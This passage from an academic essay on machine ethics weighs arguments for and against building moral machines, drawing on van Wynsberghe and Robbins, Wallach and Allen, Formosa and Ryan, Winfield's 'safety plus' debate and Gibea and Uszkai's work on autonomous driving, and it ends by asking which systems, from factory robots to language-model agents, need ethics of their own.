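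Four years after his 2013 paper, Yampolskiy co-wrote the paper by Charisi and colleagues, whose nine authors also included Matthias and Winfield. They treat machine ethics as the engineering task of making sure a machine does what society has decided it should do. They also locate the motive for good behaviour in the machine's designers, users and regulators, not in the machine. Yampolskiy could have agreed with all this while still opposing machines that judge people, but his co-authorship suggests that his disagreement with machine ethicists is narrower than he stated in 2013.

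### Whether anyone needs moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins place the burden of proof on those who want moral machines, by which they mean machines that reason about moral questions beyond safety without real-time human input. They examine seven reasons for building such machines and reject them all.

| Reason for moral machines | Objection |
|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably work where moral questions arise | Working in such a place is different from having a moral role there |
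| They would do less harm | Guards on lawnmowers and sensors on lift doors prevent harm without moral reasoning |
| They are too complex for designers to predict | Designers can restrict where they operate; nobody worries about an unpredictable program that only plays Go |
| The public would trust them more | People need evidence about the algorithm, the designer or the process, and it is inconsistent to expect both unpredictability and trust |
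| They could refuse to help people do wrong | It is often unclear what counts as misuse, and refusing limits people's freedom |
| They would reason better than people | There is no agreed standard for judging this, and people might lose the habit of moral thinking |
| Building them teaches us about morality | People's actual moral thinking depends on emotion and circumstance, not only on ethical theory |

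The objections about trust and superior reasoning seem sound. A carmaker will earn more trust by publishing its crash data than by announcing that its cars are moral. The last objection is too strong, because the designers of the program that refused to evacuate a burning house learned something from it about the theory of double effect, even if they learned nothing about psychology.

To illustrate the first objection, van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only advises the human operator, who makes the decision. The distinction between working in a morally charged setting and having a moral role is useful, but by the same distinction some machines do have a moral role. A driverless car has one in the last second before a collision, because there is no operator to advise and the car itself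 must determine what to do.

As an example of misuse, van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe a woman who has been drinking and tries to escape a violent partner by car, but the car detects alcohol and will not start. They use this to show how difficult it is to program the right response. But a car that never starts for a drunk driver is an ordinary safety device with no moral reasoning, and here it could get someone killed. An emergency button that starts the car and alerts the police might solve the problem without moral reasoning in the machine, though someone would still have to recognise that preventing drunk driving is not always the most important thing.

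"Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents" recommends a moratorium on selling robots that are claimed to have ethical reasoning skills. This would discourage misleading advertising, but a company could comply by dropping the claim without changing the robot's software.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) make a similar case in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, a reply to the makers of Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgements. They argue that engineers can make AI safer directly, just as seat belts prevent injuries without understanding ethics. They add that we hold agents accountable for their deeds, "not machines for their operations", and that Delphi obscures accountability by combining the judgements of many anonymous workers.

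Safety rarely requires a machine to reason. A seat belt works without reasoning, but it mostly protects its wearer and doesn't have to choose between people. Gibea and Uszkai (2026), in *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, mention a closer comparison, the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a car. The European Union's regulation of bull bars moved some of the risk from pedestrians to the people inside the car. A bull bar makes no decisions, but it affects who gets hurt, and legislators could decide the matter once for every car. A driverless car has to choose its position between a truck and a cyclist many times a minute, in situations that are never quite the same. People can still choose the principle in advance, but the software has to apply it.

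Hobbs and Li prefer to speak of ethical *use*. They argue that designing an ethical AI may be practically impossible, and that describing AI as ethical creates unrealistic expectations. They say the same about designing a safe AI, so their view doesn't support replacing moral machines with provably safe ones. They think people can instead design for safe and ethical use from the start.

How much the ethics of use covers depends on the human's role. Hobbs and Li distinguish systems in which a human approves every action, systems that a human supervises, and systems that act alone, for example because they are out of radio contact. If a human approves each action, the ethics of use covers nearly everything. If the system acts alone, the human may do little more than switch it on, and whether that is ethical depends on what the system will do next.

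### Machines that act beyond their designers' foresight

The strongest opposing argument comes from Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* (2009). In a passage that Winfield and colleagues quote, they consider multipurpose machines "operating untethered from their designers or owners" and responding flexibly to their surroundings. Designers cannot foresee every situation such a machine will meet, so they cannot list the right response to each. The machine must therefore take account of the harm its actions might cause when selecting them. Wallach and Allen think this goes beyond traditional product safety.

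Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would restrict where the machine operates. This has worked well in factories. Charisi and colleagues point out that earlier autonomous machines either worked in a separate space or could not do any damage, whereas a driverless car travels among the public and can kill. Waymo restricts its taxis to areas it has mapped, but even there a taxi can encounter something unexpected, such as a person pushing a wardrobe.

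A better reply to Wallach and Allen is that one cautious rule can cover thousands of situations that nobody foresaw. A car that slows down for anything it cannot identify needs neither a list of possible obstacles nor moral reasoning. The rule fails when slowing down is unsafe, as on a railway crossing or in an aircraft whose engine has failed. In those cases, every available action may hurt someone, and the software has to compare harms that no designer listed. Unforeseen situations alone therefore do not create a need for machine ethics. The need is greatest when the machine also has no safe action available.

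Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, respond to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose emphasis on safety they read as a recommendation to build only machines with ethics designed in, and none that represent moral considerations. On their definition, a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller group, because that maximises happiness, would already represent morality explicitly. They think engineers could probably build a crude version of such a car now, but leave open whether anyone should.

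The example is helpful because the car's rule is so questionable. It shows that software can represent a moral principle and still behave badly, so proving that such machines are possible does little to justify them. Formosa and Ryan also answer the objection that people disagree about ethics. They argue that people broadly agree in some areas, such as the rules of war and medical ethics, and that a machine could work within one of them. They propose asking which kind of moral machine would be appropriate, where and for what purpose, instead of arguing about moral machines in general.

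### The "safety plus" dispute

Critics say that the laboratory robots simply extend the range of safe behaviour, and that "safety plus" would describe them more accurately than "ethical". Winfield and colleagues reply with the example of a child, absorbed in her phone, who is about to walk into a large hole in the pavement. If you stop her, you keep her safe, but your action is also moral because it expresses care for her. They conclude that the intention behind an act makes it ethical. They accept that robots have no intentions of their own, but argue that an ethical robot carries out the good intentions of its designers.

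The example shows that an action can be both safe and moral, but it does not answer the charge. The engineer who put a sensor in a lift door to keep it from crushing people's hands also had good intentions, and the door works as intended. If the designer's intentions are enough to make a machine ethical, the lift door is as ethical as the robot. The reply also largely supports the first argument in this section, because it attributes the ethics to the designers.

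A better answer comes from replacing the child with an adult worker who is climbing down the hole to repair a pipe. A robot that only minimises danger would block the worker's way, as robot A did when robot H approached its hole. A considerate passer-by would not, because the worker knows the risk and has a right to take it. For the robot to behave well with both the child and the worker, its software would have to weigh a person's safety against their freedom to decide for themselves. Freedom is not a kind of safety, so "safety plus" would no longer describe what the robot does.

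By this standard, the charge is mostly fair to robot A, which gave up its own route to protect H but had only one consideration that mattered much. The charge is less fair to GenEth, which considered a driver's autonomy as well as the danger of a collision. The difference also matters for testing, because a safety engineer can measure how often a robot prevents falls but cannot tell from that number how often it should have let someone take a risk.

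### A reply from 2026

Gibea and Uszkai accept much of what the critics say. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtuous person does the right thing for the right reasons, and Gibea and Uszkai agree that a car cannot act for reasons. They still want carmakers to train cars in "functional driving phronesis", which means that a car would drive as a person with practical wisdom (*phronesis*) does, but without understanding why.

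Gibea and Uszkai focus on everyday traffic rather than dilemmas. On one road in Bucharest, three lanes widen to four, and drivers from two of the lanes want to move into the new lane to turn right. No traffic rule gives either group priority. Gibea and Uszkai would train cars to imitate an idealised version of the local driver, who might merge briskly in Bucharest but drive more gently in Thessaloniki, where there are more scooters.

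Gibea and Uszkai are right that written rules fail to cover some ordinary driving situations, not just emergencies. But they report no experiment, and they support their claim that moral training must start early by comparing cars with children, which is not evidence about cars. Their method also requires people to label which recorded manoeuvres were wise, so the designers' moral judgement would still determine how the car drives. A regulator would find that judgement harder to inspect in thousands of labels than in a written rule. In Bucharest, the authorities eventually put up a barrier that settled who could merge. Gibea and Uszkai warn that the barrier may work badly if traffic patterns change, but for now ordinary road engineering has removed the problem.

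### Which systems need what

Engineering ethics comes closest to being enough when a machine can stop safely while a person makes the difficult decisions, as a factory robot clearly can. AI Clinician, an experimental system that Burton and colleagues discuss, is a less clear case. It uses 48 measurements to recommend doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. A clinician decides whether to follow the advice, so the system does not seem to need moral rules of its own. But busy clinicians may stop questioning it, and the software would then be making the decisions although nobody had chosen to let it. The hospital would need to check how often clinicians overrule it, and whether they do so when they should.

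Driverless cars and aircraft in an emergency have to act within seconds, and their actions move danger from one person to another. Someone has to decide how they should distribute that danger, and the software has to apply the decision. This may require only a few limits and weights, which people can choose and publish in advance. The car would not need to understand a moral theory, and its makers would have no reason to call it a moral agent.

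The case for machine ethics is strongest for general-purpose systems such as language-model agents, because their designers cannot list all the tasks they will perform, let alone the right way to perform each one. But the evidence that developers can reliably build in good values is also weakest for these systems. In Anthropic's experiments, some moral training carried over to new situations, but its researchers report that it often does not. Nobody should yet rely on these systems' own ethics to keep people alive. If a company can't surround such a system with simple, testable limits like the taxi company's speed cap, it should not let the system control a car's brakes.
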